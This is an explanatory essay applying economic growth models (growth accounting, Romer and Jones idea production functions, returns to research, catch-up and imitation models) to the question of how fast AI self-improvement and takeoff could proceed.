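# Growth models of AI takeoff, and whether imitation can replace new ideas in self-improvement

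## What do economists mean by growth, and what is an AI takeoff?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Part of it comes from using more inputs, such as machines, buildings and hours of work. The rest comes from getting more output from each unit of input. Economists have long disagreed about how much each part matters. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, surveyed decades of attempts to measure this and found no clear consensus.

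An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI advances from roughly human-level capability, or from small economic effects, to far beyond. Forecasters study it with growth models because AI research resembles the part of an economy that produces new techniques. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and the AI systems that researchers build now do some of the research. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation and uses the model's stock of technology to represent the efficiency of AI algorithms.

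### Growth accounting and what it leaves over

The usual way to divide growth into its parts is growth accounting, which Robert Solow put on its modern footing in 1957. He began with a production function, a rule for how much output Q an economy can make from its capital K and its labour L:

Q = A × f(K, L)

The multiplier A stands for everything that lets the same capital and labour yield more. Nobody can observe A directly. Statisticians can observe the other three quantities, so they get the growth of A by subtraction:

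growth of A = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

Economists call A total factor productivity, or TFP. Suppose an economy's output grew 3% in a year while its capital grew 4% and its labour 1%. Owners of capital receive a third of all income and workers two thirds. Capital then accounts for a third of 4%, or about 1.33 percentage points of growth, and labour for two thirds of 1%, or about 0.67. Together they account for 2 points, and the remaining 1 point is TFP growth.

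The subtraction uses income shares as weights in place of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. The elasticity of output to capital is hard to observe, but if each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output, the elasticity equals the input's share of income, which anyone can look up in the national accounts. Where firms can charge more than the cost of their last unit, the shares differ from the elasticities, which makes the TFP figure inaccurate. Hulten saw no way around this problem within Solow's method.

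A real case looks much like the invented one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), reported that US private business outside farming raised its output by 2.6% in 2025, with capital up 2.7% and labour up 1.1%. The two inputs together grew 1.7%, which implies a capital share a little above a third, and TFP grew 0.8%. (The last digit does not quite add up because of rounding.)

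TFP is a residual, so it includes more than technological change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists technological change as one of several sources, along with economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to better uses. Resources can move to better uses with little change in technique. For example, Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* cites a study that found the US economy grew faster as discrimination against women and Black workers in higher-level jobs declined. A firm that installs a ten-year-old process also raises national TFP, just as an inventor does.

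TFP growth can also be mismeasured. Hulten cites an advisory commission that estimated in 1996 that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 points a year because it missed improvements in quality. If the same error affected all prices, measured output growth would be too low by the same amount. In the worked case above, correcting it would raise TFP growth from 1% to 1.6% without any new inventions. The yearly figures are also suspect. TFP contributed 1.5 points to the growth of US output per hour in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025, and it is hard to believe that American firms had half as many good ideas in the second year.

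The residual also leaves out some ideas because, as Hulten points out, A includes only improvements that cost nothing. If a company pays for research and statisticians count that research as capital, the resulting growth counts as a contribution from capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does count research and development as capital, and it supplied 0.7 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital in 2024. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

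### Why ideas are unlike machines

Growth theorists pay most attention to new techniques because technology is, as Romer (1989) described it in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a nonrival, partially excludable good. An input is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it (Romer 1990). In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 conversation, Clancy and Besiroglu explain that a building is rival because the more people work in it, the less space each of them has. Any number of people, however, can use the Python programming language or the chain rule at the same time. Romer also cited cases of alleged industrial theft after which Du Pont could still make Lycra by its secret process and Intel could still use its chip designs.

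This matters for growth because doubling capital and labour is enough to double output, even if the stock of ideas stays the same. Someone who wants to double the output of a computer factory can build an identical factory next door and hire the same number of workers for it, without having to invent the computer again. If the bigger economy also has more people looking for ideas, and they find some, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and every model in which growth feeds on itself builds on it.

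### Innovation and imitation, levels and growth

Because ideas are nonrival, a producer can improve its technique by copying others as well as by inventing something new. Innovation is finding a technique that nobody had before, and it moves the frontier, which is the best technique that exists at a given time. Imitation, or adoption, is taking up a technique that someone else already has. It brings the producer closer to the frontier without moving the frontier itself.

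Suppose a baker innovates by working out that dough left overnight in the cold needs no kneading. The baker across the street asks how she did it and imitates her. Both bakeries now produce more loaves per hour of work. A statistician with only their accounts would see two equal gains in TFP and could not tell who had the idea. Imitation can also produce fast growth. Besiroglu points to double-digit growth in East Asia in the 1960s and 1970s, when those economies were catching up, while Clancy puts growth in the United States at a steady rate of about 2% a year for more than a century.

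A level effect is a one-off gain, while a growth effect changes the rate of all later gains. For example, two colleagues start on the same salary. One gets an immediate 10% rise and then the usual 2% a year. The other gets no immediate rise but 3% a year from then on. The first earns more for nearly ten years, but then the second overtakes her, and after 35 years he earns about 28% more than she does. Her 10% rise was a level effect because it kept her salary 10% higher than it would have been without making it grow any faster, whereas his extra percentage point a year was a growth effect.

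A level effect and a growth effect can look identical over a short stretch of data. If an economy takes ten years to absorb a 10% level gain, its growth rate will be about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then drop back, and in year five nobody can be sure which kind of gain it was. A single invention also has only a level effect once everyone has it, so lasting growth requires a stream of inventions.

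### The same subtraction in AI

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more compute (computation and the chips that do it) and partly because they find ways to get more from each unit of compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the same capability takes a third of the compute it took last year, efficiency has tripled. In their simplest example, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

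Algorithmic progress can be calculated much as TFP is. Suppose a developer trains a new model on four times the compute of last year's, and last year's methods would have needed twelve times the compute to match it. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has then grown twelvefold. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 4. Where Solow would subtract percentage growth rates, the developer divides 12 by 4 and attributes the remaining factor of 3 to algorithmic progress.

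So the factor of 3 is also a residual, with the same faults. It includes both training methods that the developer's staff invented and methods they read about in a competitor's paper. If the developer also bought better data and nobody counted data as an input, it includes that gain too. Errors in the compute figures also affect it. If physical compute had grown sixfold, efficiency would only have doubled. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models released since 2024 as uncertain. The published estimates of efficiency growth that they collect range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending in part on how much of the development process they cover.

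Some of the work that Cunningham and colleagues review suggests that efficiency has improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. If that is right, the growth of A depends on the scale at which it is measured, and treating A as a single number, as the simple growth equation does, is a simplification.

Because the residual mixes invention with adoption, it is hard to use it to tell whether AI progress can run on known techniques. The residual could grow quickly because a developer is making new discoveries or because it is working through a backlog of other people's discoveries.

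### Two meanings of takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" in two main senses. In one, which comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far above it. Its speed is how long that passage takes, so a takeoff over days is fast and one over decades is slow. This sense depends only on the capability of the AI systems, regardless of what happens in the rest of the economy.

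The other sense of takeoff is based on output. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reproduces the version that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid by current standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly four times the rate of about 5% implied by the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 estimate that the world economy doubles every 15 years or so. Read literally, the definition counts a world in which growth never picks up as "fast", because output never doubles in four years. The definition therefore only makes sense for someone who expects a one-year doubling sooner or later.

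Economists tend to set a threshold growth rate instead. In the definitions Cunningham gathered, William Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, and Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as growth above 30%.

A takeoff could be fast in capability and slow in economic output, or the reverse. Systems might go from human level to far beyond it in a month, but the factories and power plants needed to raise output might take years to build, so output would still double over four years before it first doubled within one. Or output might double within a year because firms everywhere had started using systems that were barely improving. Surveys suggest that AI researchers distinguish between capability and economic use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines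 that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. They warn that the wording of a question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, but the gap here is 69 years.

### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

The process that might drive a takeoff is called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term to mean very different things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified these uses in a note. All of them involve some feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the making of better models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that can design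 and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies simply become more and more productive.

It is convenient to define recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI systems contributing to the making of better AI systems, because this leaves open how strong the effect is. Recursive self-improvement in this sense already happens and isn't new, but that tells us little about how much it speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger claim that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. If a company progresses faster after doubling its staff and data centres, that acceleration doesn't qualify, because it came from added inputs.

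AI can help improve AI without causing self-sustaining acceleration, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the number of researchers and chips is fixed, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose also that each doubling yields AI systems that make research 20% faster. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 15 months, and the third nearly 19. Progress slows even though AI is improving AI the whole time. If each doubling instead makes research 80% faster, the second takes 10 months and the third a little over 8, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. In this model, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into six years. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion, meaning that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.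 No real system would do that, but the mathematical definition helps distinguish this kind of growth from others.

Full automation of research is different from self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because progress could slow even if machines did all of the research. This could happen if improvements got harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them, or if research had to wait on some scarce input. Their definition of self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't require full automation, since the company can keep its human researchers as long as it hires no more of them.

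An acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. One of their examples is the efficiency of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels now run at 50% of the efficiency the hardware allows, AI systems that are very good at rewriting them can double that efficiency only once, which is a level effect no matter how quickly it happens.

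## When does research that builds on its own results speed up?

The calculation with doublings that each took 50% more work depended on two numbers: how much harder each improvement is than the last, and how much faster AI makes the search. Growth economists combine the same two forces in one equation, which they call an idea production function. They wrote it for whole economies and human researchers, but it carries over to AI algorithms with little change:

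yearly addition to A = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of technology or, for AI, algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to work with:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as many improvements in a year. Economists usually put it below 1, because two teams may find the same trick and some experiments cannot start until others finish. With λ = 0.6, ten times as many researchers make only about four times as many improvements.

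The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. Earlier discoveries do help, so the team's yearly addition to A still doubles, but that isn't enough to keep the growth rate constant. If β were negative, a fixed human staff could make technology grow faster and faster without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues find no support for a negative β in the evidence from agriculture, semiconductors or software.

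### Romer's model and Jones's

Romer set λ to 1 and β to 0. The growth rate is then c × L, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. Romer acknowledged that this unbounded growth was closer to an assumption of his model than a result. He saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

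The number of researchers has risen enormously while growth has barely changed. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that income per person in the United States grew 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994. Jones had argued earlier, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), that data from industrialised countries contradict models in which a larger research effort brings permanently faster growth. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which β is above zero.

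With β above zero, the growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn. If A grows at a rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn ÷ β

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Technology comes from research, but steady growth requires ever more researchers. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year and λ is half of β, technology grows 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate g falls towards zero, though the level of technology A keeps rising.

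The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. When cumulative research effort doubles, A doubles r times. In steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as the number of researchers, so A grows r times as fast.

The two models predict different results if a government doubles the number of researchers once. In Romer's model, growth is twice as fast from then on, which is a growth effect. In Jones's model, growth jumps at first, but as A rises above its old path, further ideas become harder to find and growth falls back to λn/β. This leaves only a level effect, with A ending up 2^r times as high as it would have been, or 26% higher if r is a third.

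### How much harder do ideas get?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested Romer's assumption that research productivity stays constant. They measured it by dividing the growth of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known result concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

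Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) give fuller figures in their working paper of the same title. They estimated the number of researchers across the whole US economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. This measure of research effort rose by a factor of 23 from the 1930s to the 2000s. TFP growth fell somewhat over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

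Defenders of Romer's assumption answered national figures like these by arguing that a larger economy makes more products, so each product may have the same number of researchers as before and improve at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products and firms.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
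| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not estimated |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% or −3.7% | not estimated |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of measuring the research. Cotton is the only case in the study where research productivity rose over the whole period, and it did so on only one measure. In some cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a young field can apparently get easier for a while. Research productivity stayed roughly constant in fewer than one in twenty of the firms.

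Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, even though research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because chip density grew so quickly. It grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so each 1% of progress made the next 1% only 0.2% harder to get (7 ÷ 35 = 0.2). In the wider economy, where TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, each 1% of progress made the next more than 3% harder. Chip research productivity fell so fast because the industry put so many more people on the problem and used up its ideas sooner.

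These values of β assume that λ is 1, but the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put this ratio, r, at about a third for the US economy and about 5 for chips. The figure for chips holds only if the industry gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere, which is hard to believe because it depends on optics and chemistry. They also cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that r for the economy is nearer three fifths. As research has taken a growing share of the workforce, the average researcher has become less able, which accounts for part of the fall in research productivity. A company that runs many copies of its best AI model wouldn't have this problem.

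Even if the data are right, diminishing returns may not be the explanation. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating as it should, which could have other causes. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. If that shift caused much of the decline, the true β is lower and r is higher. But according to the website Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund used the same method abroad and found a decline there too, so it is not unique to American institutions.

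### When software supplies the researchers

Up to this point L has stood for people, and a better algorithm does not create more people. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose too that each improvement cuts the compute needed to run a model as much as the compute needed to train it. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in step with A, and A can take its place in the equation:

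growth rate of A = c × A^λ ÷ A^β = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore speeds up with every doubling if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and slows down if λ is smaller (r below 1). If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential, but this would be a coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration as an elasticity above 1, meaning that a 1% rise in A raises the yearly addition to A by more than 1%.

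The two cases in the earlier calculation fit this scheme, with r at about 0.45 where progress slowed and about 1.45 where it sped up. Trammell and Korinek read the literature as placing r above 1 for real AI software.

To see how much r matters, take β = 0.5 and suppose that efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year. A starts at 1. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2, and solving the equation gives

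A after t years = (1 − 0.0693 × t)^(−10)

The 0.0693 is the starting growth rate, 0.693, multiplied by λ − β, which is 0.1. The exponent is −1 divided by λ − β. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and both minus signs become plus signs.

| Efficiency gain after | r = 0.8 | r = 1 (plain doubling) | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20-fold | 32-fold | 70-fold |
| 10 years | 190-fold | 1,024-fold | 135,000-fold |
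| 14 years | 880-fold | 16,384-fold | 2 quadrillion-fold |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first few years. The first doubling takes 11.6 months with r = 1.2 and 12.4 months with r = 0.8. But each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before with r = 1.2, and about 7% more with r = 0.8. By year ten, the next doubling takes less than four months with r = 1.2 and about 21 months with r = 0.8. Even the "fading" case, r = 0.8, yields a 190-fold gain in ten years, which would be enormous in most industries.

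### What it means for a model to diverge

After about 14.4 years, the bracket in the formula for r = 1.2 reaches zero and A becomes infinite. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and Cunningham and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion. Even at year 14, a training run that once took 100,000 chips three months would take a single chip less than a millisecond. Some assumption in the equation must fail long before then, perhaps because algorithms come close to the best possible or because β rises.

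The date of divergence is therefore not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to r. With β still at 0.5, an r of 1.1 moves it to year 29 and an r of 1.4 to year 7. The divergence does show that nothing within the model stops the acceleration, so whatever stops it has to come from outside. How much progress happens first depends on where that limit lies, which the equation does not specify.

The ratio r also doesn't determine how quickly growth speeds up. If β were 0.05 and λ were 0.06, r would still be 1.2, but the divergence would come after 144 years, and the gain at year ten would be about 1,300-fold, not much more than the 1,024-fold gain from doubling every year. Exponents this small are a real possibility, because the data on human research mostly constrain their ratio rather than their individual values. Trammell and Korinek discuss growth models in which both exponents are effectively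 zero. In one version, experiments must be done in sequence, so the growth rate approaches a ceiling however many researchers there are. Automating research would then only bring growth up to that ceiling sooner.

However, λ could be higher for AI than for people. A research budget for humans has to be divided among separate brains that communicate slowly, while a budget for AI can also pay for larger systems. Trammell and Korinek also cite an argument that ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations of existing ideas at once. If that is right, larger models might face a lower β. Both suggestions are plausible but speculative.

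The slowdown when r is below 1 also depends on the stock of chips staying fixed. If chips grow at a rate n, the number of AI researchers grows at g + n, and the condition for steady growth becomes λ(g + n) = βg. Solving it gives

g = λn ÷ (β − λ)

A loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress much faster, as long as someone keeps adding chips. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as the stock of chips. If human researchers did the work and their number grew at the same rate as the chips, efficiency would grow only 0.8 times as fast as the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek derive the same formula for a whole economy in which machines do the research. In that economy, an r of a third is far too low for an explosion, but automation still raises long-run technology growth from a third of the rate of population growth to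 a half.

### The argument from economic history

People who expect AI to cause explosive growth often argue that the world economy has sped up in a similar way before. It once took centuries to double in size, and more recently it has doubled every 20 to 25 years. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explains this acceleration with the same loop, with people in place of software. For most of history the food supply limited the population. Better ploughs fed more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. Michael Kremer made this argument in 1993 using estimates of world population going back a million years. David Roodman later fitted a hyperbolic curve, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output.

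Although r for the economy is only about a third, growth sped up instead of fading because better technology also increased the population and its stock of tools, and the additional people and tools produced still more food. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the condition for hyperbolic growth in an economy where AI can replace workers, and the same algebra covers a population limited by food. Suppose that doubling all the people and tools, with no change in technology, multiplies output by 2^a. If land is plentiful, a is close to 1, and if land is scarce, a is lower. Growth is hyperbolic when r + a is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, so a only has to be above 0.68.

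For software on fixed chips, a is zero because running more AI researchers does not produce more chips, so r has to exceed 1 by itself. Therefore, even if this account of history is correct, it mainly supports a loop in which AI also helps to build more machines. It is much weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

The account also has to explain why the acceleration stopped. Suppose that world output was growing 0.1% a year two thousand years ago, and that the growth rate then rose with the square root of output. The formula for divergence gives 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.001), or 2,000 years, so output should be approaching infinity about now. Instead, growth in the richest economies levelled off. Besiroglu attributes this to the demographic transition, when people stopped turning extra income into larger families. That cut the link from A to L, and Jones's model predicts that output growth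 should then settle near the rate of population growth. AI would restore the link, because anyone with money could buy more AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this moderately strong evidence for explosive growth. The model explains both the acceleration and the levelling off with one mechanism, which counts in its favor. But economists already knew both facts when they built it, and there is only one world economy to test it on.

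The early data are also poor. Nobody measured world output in the year 1, and Besiroglu himself says that the data "isn't very good", although he thinks they are good enough to show that growth accelerated. They are probably not good enough to show the shape of the acceleration, which the argument depends on. Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady exponential rate and a fast transition to the next. If he is right, the history consists of a few jumps, which may have had different causes, rather than a smooth curve that can be extended into the future. Besiroglu leaves open whether explosive growth from AI would be a new mode or more of the old acceleration.

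Another objection is that institutions may have mattered more than the number of people. For example, if secure property rights caused the Industrial Revolution, adding researchers might not repeat it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason to be less confident, but reply that their basic argument doesn't need the history, because it rests on ideas being nonrival and on money being able to buy more AI workers.

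Economic theory gives no reason to expect rising output to speed up growth as strongly in AI as it has in the world economy. The strength of this effect is a pure number, with no unit of time, so a forecaster could estimate it from two thousand years of world output and apply it to AI, changing only the speed. But β varies widely even among the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied over the same few decades. It is 0.2 for chips and, on one measure, 7.2 for corn.

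## How much growth can an economy get by copying?

The models in the last section describe the frontier, where every improvement has to be new to the world. Most countries and firms are behind it, and they can grow by adopting techniques that others already use. Economists have modelled this kind of growth separately since the 1960s. Their models differ on how fast followers catch up and whether all of them do, but in nearly all of them a follower that only copies cannot grow faster than the frontier for long.

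### The gap as a source of growth

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began with the example of American farmers. Farmers with more schooling adopted productive new methods earlier, probably because they were better at telling promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer who learned little from the technical journals was prudent to wait until his educated friends had tried a new method. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of this correlation could be spurious, because prosperous, progressive families tend to raise children who are educated and open to new methods.

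They turned the idea into two small models. Both distinguish A, the technology in use, from T, the technology that would be in use if every known technique spread instantly. In both, T grows at a constant rate g that the models do not explain.

The simpler model has a fixed lag, so that A today equals T some number of years ago. More education shortens the lag. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. If T grows 2% a year, a country with a 45-year lag has an A equal to 41% of T. Cutting the lag to 15 years would raise that to 74%. Faster adoption can therefore raise the level of A by a lot, but it doesn't raise its long-run growth rate. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter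 of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable that the lag in this model doesn't depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. In their other model, the follower closes a fixed fraction c of the gap each year (c now stands for the speed of catch-up, not for the constant in the research equation):

yearly addition to A = c × (T − A)

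A follower far behind grows quickly because the gap is large compared with what it already has. As the gap narrows, the follower's growth falls to g, and from then on it stays at c ÷ (c + g) of the frontier. With c at 8% and g at 2%, that is 80%. With c at 1%, it is a third, but the follower still ends up growing 2% a year. Education therefore determines how far behind a country ends up, but not its long-run growth rate. If T stops growing, every follower closes its gap completely and then stops growing too.

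The equation gives absurdly high growth rates for very poor countries. If a country's productivity is 10% of the frontier's, the gap is nine times the country's own productivity. Closing 8% of that gap in a year would raise its productivity by 72%.

### Followers that keep pace and followers that fall behind

The logistic form avoids this by putting a ceiling on catch-up growth:

growth rate of the follower = c × (1 − follower's share of frontier productivity)

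With c at 8%, a follower at 10% of the frontier grows 8% × 0.9, or 7.2% a year. Its growth slows as it catches up, and its share of the frontier stops rising once it grows only as fast as the frontier does. If the frontier grows 2% a year, that happens at 1 − 2/8, or 75% of the frontier.

The table shows three follower economies that all start at 10% of frontier productivity. Each entry gives the economy's growth rate, with its share of frontier productivity in brackets.

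| Year | c = 8%, frontier grows 2% | c = 8%, frontier stands still | c = 1%, frontier grows 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% (10%) | 7.2% (10%) | 0.9% (10%) |
| 20 | 6.0% (25%) | 5.2% (35%) | 0.9% (8%) |
| 40 | 4.2% (47%) | 2.1% (73%) | 0.9% (6%) |
| 60 | 2.9% (64%) | 0.6% (93%) | 0.9% (5%) |
| 100 | 2.1% (74%) | 0.0% (almost 100%) | 1.0% (3%) |

If the frontier stands still, the follower becomes ten times as productive and then stops growing. But in the first year it grows at 7.2% whether or not the frontier is moving, and even after 20 years the growth rates in the two cases differ by less than a percentage point. So we can't tell from a follower's fast growth alone, in a country or an AI developer, whether anyone is still inventing.

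The economy in the last column keeps growing but falls ever further behind the frontier, because its growth rate can't exceed c, which is 1%, however much there is to copy. The same happens to any follower that only copies if its c is below the frontier's growth rate.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, suggest that a bigger gap may not keep helping because distant technologies may be harder to adopt. For example, a combine harvester is of little use on a two-hectare farm, even if the farmer knows how to build one. Basu and Weil (1996), in *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, developed a similar model in which techniques spread slowly even though knowledge flows freely and adoption costs nothing. Stokey (2012), in *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, finds that a developing economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology.

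Benhabib and Spiegel tested the logistic form against Nelson and Phelps's, using data on TFP growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. One parameter in their equation equals 1 if catch-up is logistic and −1 if it follows Nelson and Phelps. Their main estimates of it were 2.3 and 3.2, which favour the logistic form. They calculated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to grow as fast as the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

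This is less impressive than it sounds, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that it "predicted". They say themselves that the exercise is not a formal test. They could only calculate a threshold after dropping the constant from the equation, because with the constant included, the estimates implied that schooling reduces a country's own innovation. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the data no longer clearly favoured either form. Some countries fairly clearly fell behind for decades, but it is less clear that they would have kept falling behind forever. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold.

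A follower can also innovate, and Benhabib and Spiegel add that innovation to its growth rate. If the follower in the first column added one percentage point a year from its own inventions, it would settle at 87.5% of the frontier instead of 75%. To catch up completely, it would need to add 2 points a year, as much as the leader does.

### What copying costs

If followers get new techniques for free, a firm has little reason to do its own research, and Nelson and Phelps don't explain why anyone innovates. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin 1995, published in a journal in 1997) answers that copying costs money too. In its model, the leading country invents new intermediate goods, such as machines and components, and the follower pays to copy them. Copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, but it gets more expensive as fewer uncopied goods remain.

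In the simplest version of this rule, the cost of copying rises in proportion to the follower's technology level as a share of the leader's, so the follower's growth rate is a constant divided by that share. If the constant is 1.5%, a follower at 25% of the leader's level grows 6% a year, and one at 50% grows 3%. A follower at 75% grows 2%, and if the leader also grows 2%, the follower gets no closer.

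With this rule every follower ends up growing as fast as the leader, because copying becomes almost free for a country that is far enough behind. Benhabib and Spiegel show that a small change to the rule produces the logistic form: the cost of copying rises without limit near the frontier but never falls below some minimum. A country too poor to pay that minimum quickly enough then falls further and further behind the leader. So whether every country eventually grows as fast as the leader depends on how much copying costs those furthest behind.

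The best-known figures on the cost of copying come from firms that were already good at it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) uses data on 48 new products from American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation was no cheaper. The imitator still had to design its own version, build a plant and find customers.

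If copying a product costs 65% as much as inventing it, the same budget pays for about one and a half times as many products. That is useful, but copying is still far from free. The sample is small and old, however, and covers physical products. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) still described the evidence on how well firms can protect their inventions as "scattered and unsystematic". Something that a competitor can copy by reading a paper, such as a formula, probably costs much less than 65% of the original price to copy.

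Cheap copying helps followers, but it can reduce the supply of inventions to copy. Barro and Sala-i-Martin find that when intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, a 1994 working paper, models a world economy in which all countries eventually grow at the same rate. That rate depends on research everywhere, and each country's productivity ranking depends on how quickly it adopts inventions.

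### East Asia's catch-up and slowdown

The fastest sustained growth on record has come from countries that were catching up. Japan's economy grew about 10% a year in the 1960s, about 4% in the later 1970s and the 1980s, and about 1% since the early 1990s. China grew about 10% a year for three decades after its reforms began in 1978, and about 5% in 2024. These slowdowns look like what the catch-up models predict, although Japan's slowdown also had other causes, including an ageing population and the collapse of a property bubble.

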